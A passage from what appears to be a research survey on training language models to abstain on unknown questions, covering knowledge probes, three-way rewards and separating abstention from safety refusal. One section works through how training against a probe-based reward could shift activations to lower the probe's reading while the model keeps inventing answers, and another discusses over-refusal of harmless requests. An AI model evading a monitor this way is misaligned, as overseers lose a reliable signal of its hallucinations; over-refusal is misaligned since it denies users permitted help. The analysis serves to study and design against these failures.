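On CRAG, the same rough calculation gives a separation of 0.8 for the original Llama model and 1.9 for the model trained with the three-way reward, so training did more than move the threshold. Wei and colleagues describe the result as a better ability to recognise the knowledge boundary. But behaviour alone can't show whether the internal signal became more accurate or the decision to answer came to depend more on a signal that was already there.

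The second explanation fits much of the earlier evidence. Brzezinka found models with strong familiarity signals that never abstained, and features from Gemma's base model affected abstention in its chat version. A reward could connect such a signal to the decision to abstain without improving the signal itself. Wei and colleagues' evidence for better recognition comes from answers, abstentions and output confidence, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing probes from before and after training would test them more directly.

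Damani and colleagues' linear probe is the only internal measurement in these training studies, and its result is inconclusive. They trained it on the final layer of the model trained only for accuracy, where it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The final layer mostly chooses the next word, so earlier layers could contain a better signal. They didn't report a probe on the model trained with the Brier score. They hypothesize that this model is better calibrated on new topics partly because it can use the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answer.

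If a model's signal of what it knows is poorly connected to its decision to abstain, a modest amount of training on varied questions might be enough. If the signal itself is weak, rewarding abstention won't make the model decline the right questions. Associated hallucinations, in which a model recalls a fact about a familiar name but the fact doesn't answer the question, look like the second case, because probes barely separated them from correct answers and abstention training did little to reduce them.

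### Training on the signal itself

Developers could also use an internal signal directly. The simplest way is to leave the model unchanged and use a classifier to decide when to intervene. Wagner's probe worked this way, selecting which questions got a warning about false premises, and the classifier that reads the Commit-Abstain Circuit could be used this way too. A second way is to give the classifier's output to the model as an input. Damani and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Sabrina Mielke and colleagues trained a model to word its replies according to a confidence estimate from a separate probe.

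A third way is to make the probe part of the reward, for example by penalising answers when it detects missing knowledge. This would provide a training signal even for questions without an answer key. The danger is that training can change the reading instead of the behaviour. In the two-number example from the first section, questions about invented novels had an average activation of (4, 5), and the abstention direction was (0.6, 0.8). A probe along this direction gives

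0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4

Suppose the penalty applies to answers with a reading above 3. The model can avoid the penalty by abstaining, but training could instead shift the activation to (1.6, 1.8), where the reading is 2.4. The model would then keep inventing authors, and the developers could no longer use the probe to detect these hallucinations.

Taking the reading from a frozen copy of the original model would prevent this, because training couldn't alter the copy. But the copy's readings would go out of date as the trained model learned or forgot facts, just as the fixed labels in refusal-aware fine-tuning do. Developers could also reserve some probes for testing, together with questions whose answers people have checked. Even an accurate familiarity probe would be a poor reward by itself, since it would give a high score to any answer about a famous person. Rewarding correct answers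 avoids that problem and doesn't directly train the model to change a probe's readings.

### Training the decision and its grounds separately

In Son and colleagues' commit-then-specify account, a model first decides to decline and then specifies why. This suggests that training could be split the same way, with one part teaching the model when to decline and another teaching it to recognise and state the right grounds. Son and colleagues didn't test this. They varied the order of abstention and safety training, but each stage taught the decision and the grounds together.

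This approach might keep abstention training from causing over-refusal. Suppose again that a model declines when its values for missing knowledge and harm add up to more than 3. A question about an invented novel has a missing-knowledge value of 2, so the model makes up an author. A harmless question about killing a computer process has a harm value of 2, so the model answers it. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 stops the hallucination, but the model then refuses the harmless question too. If the threshold stays at 3 and the missing-knowledge value is doubled instead, the total for the novel question rises to 4 and the total for the process question stays at 2, so the model declines only the question about the novel.

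If this picture is right, training should strengthen the signals for unknown and harmful requests separately and leave their shared threshold alone. Teaching the decision to refuse first, on a mixture of both kinds of request, could make the spillover worse. Separate training would also let developers penalize mistakes differently, since a wrong date and a harmful instruction don't do the same damage. But this approach assumes that training can change one signal without affecting the other or the decision, and fine-tuning usually changes many parts of a model at once. The results for three-way rewards don't settle this either, because they come from factual and reasoning questions and don't show whether the models also refused more harmless requests.
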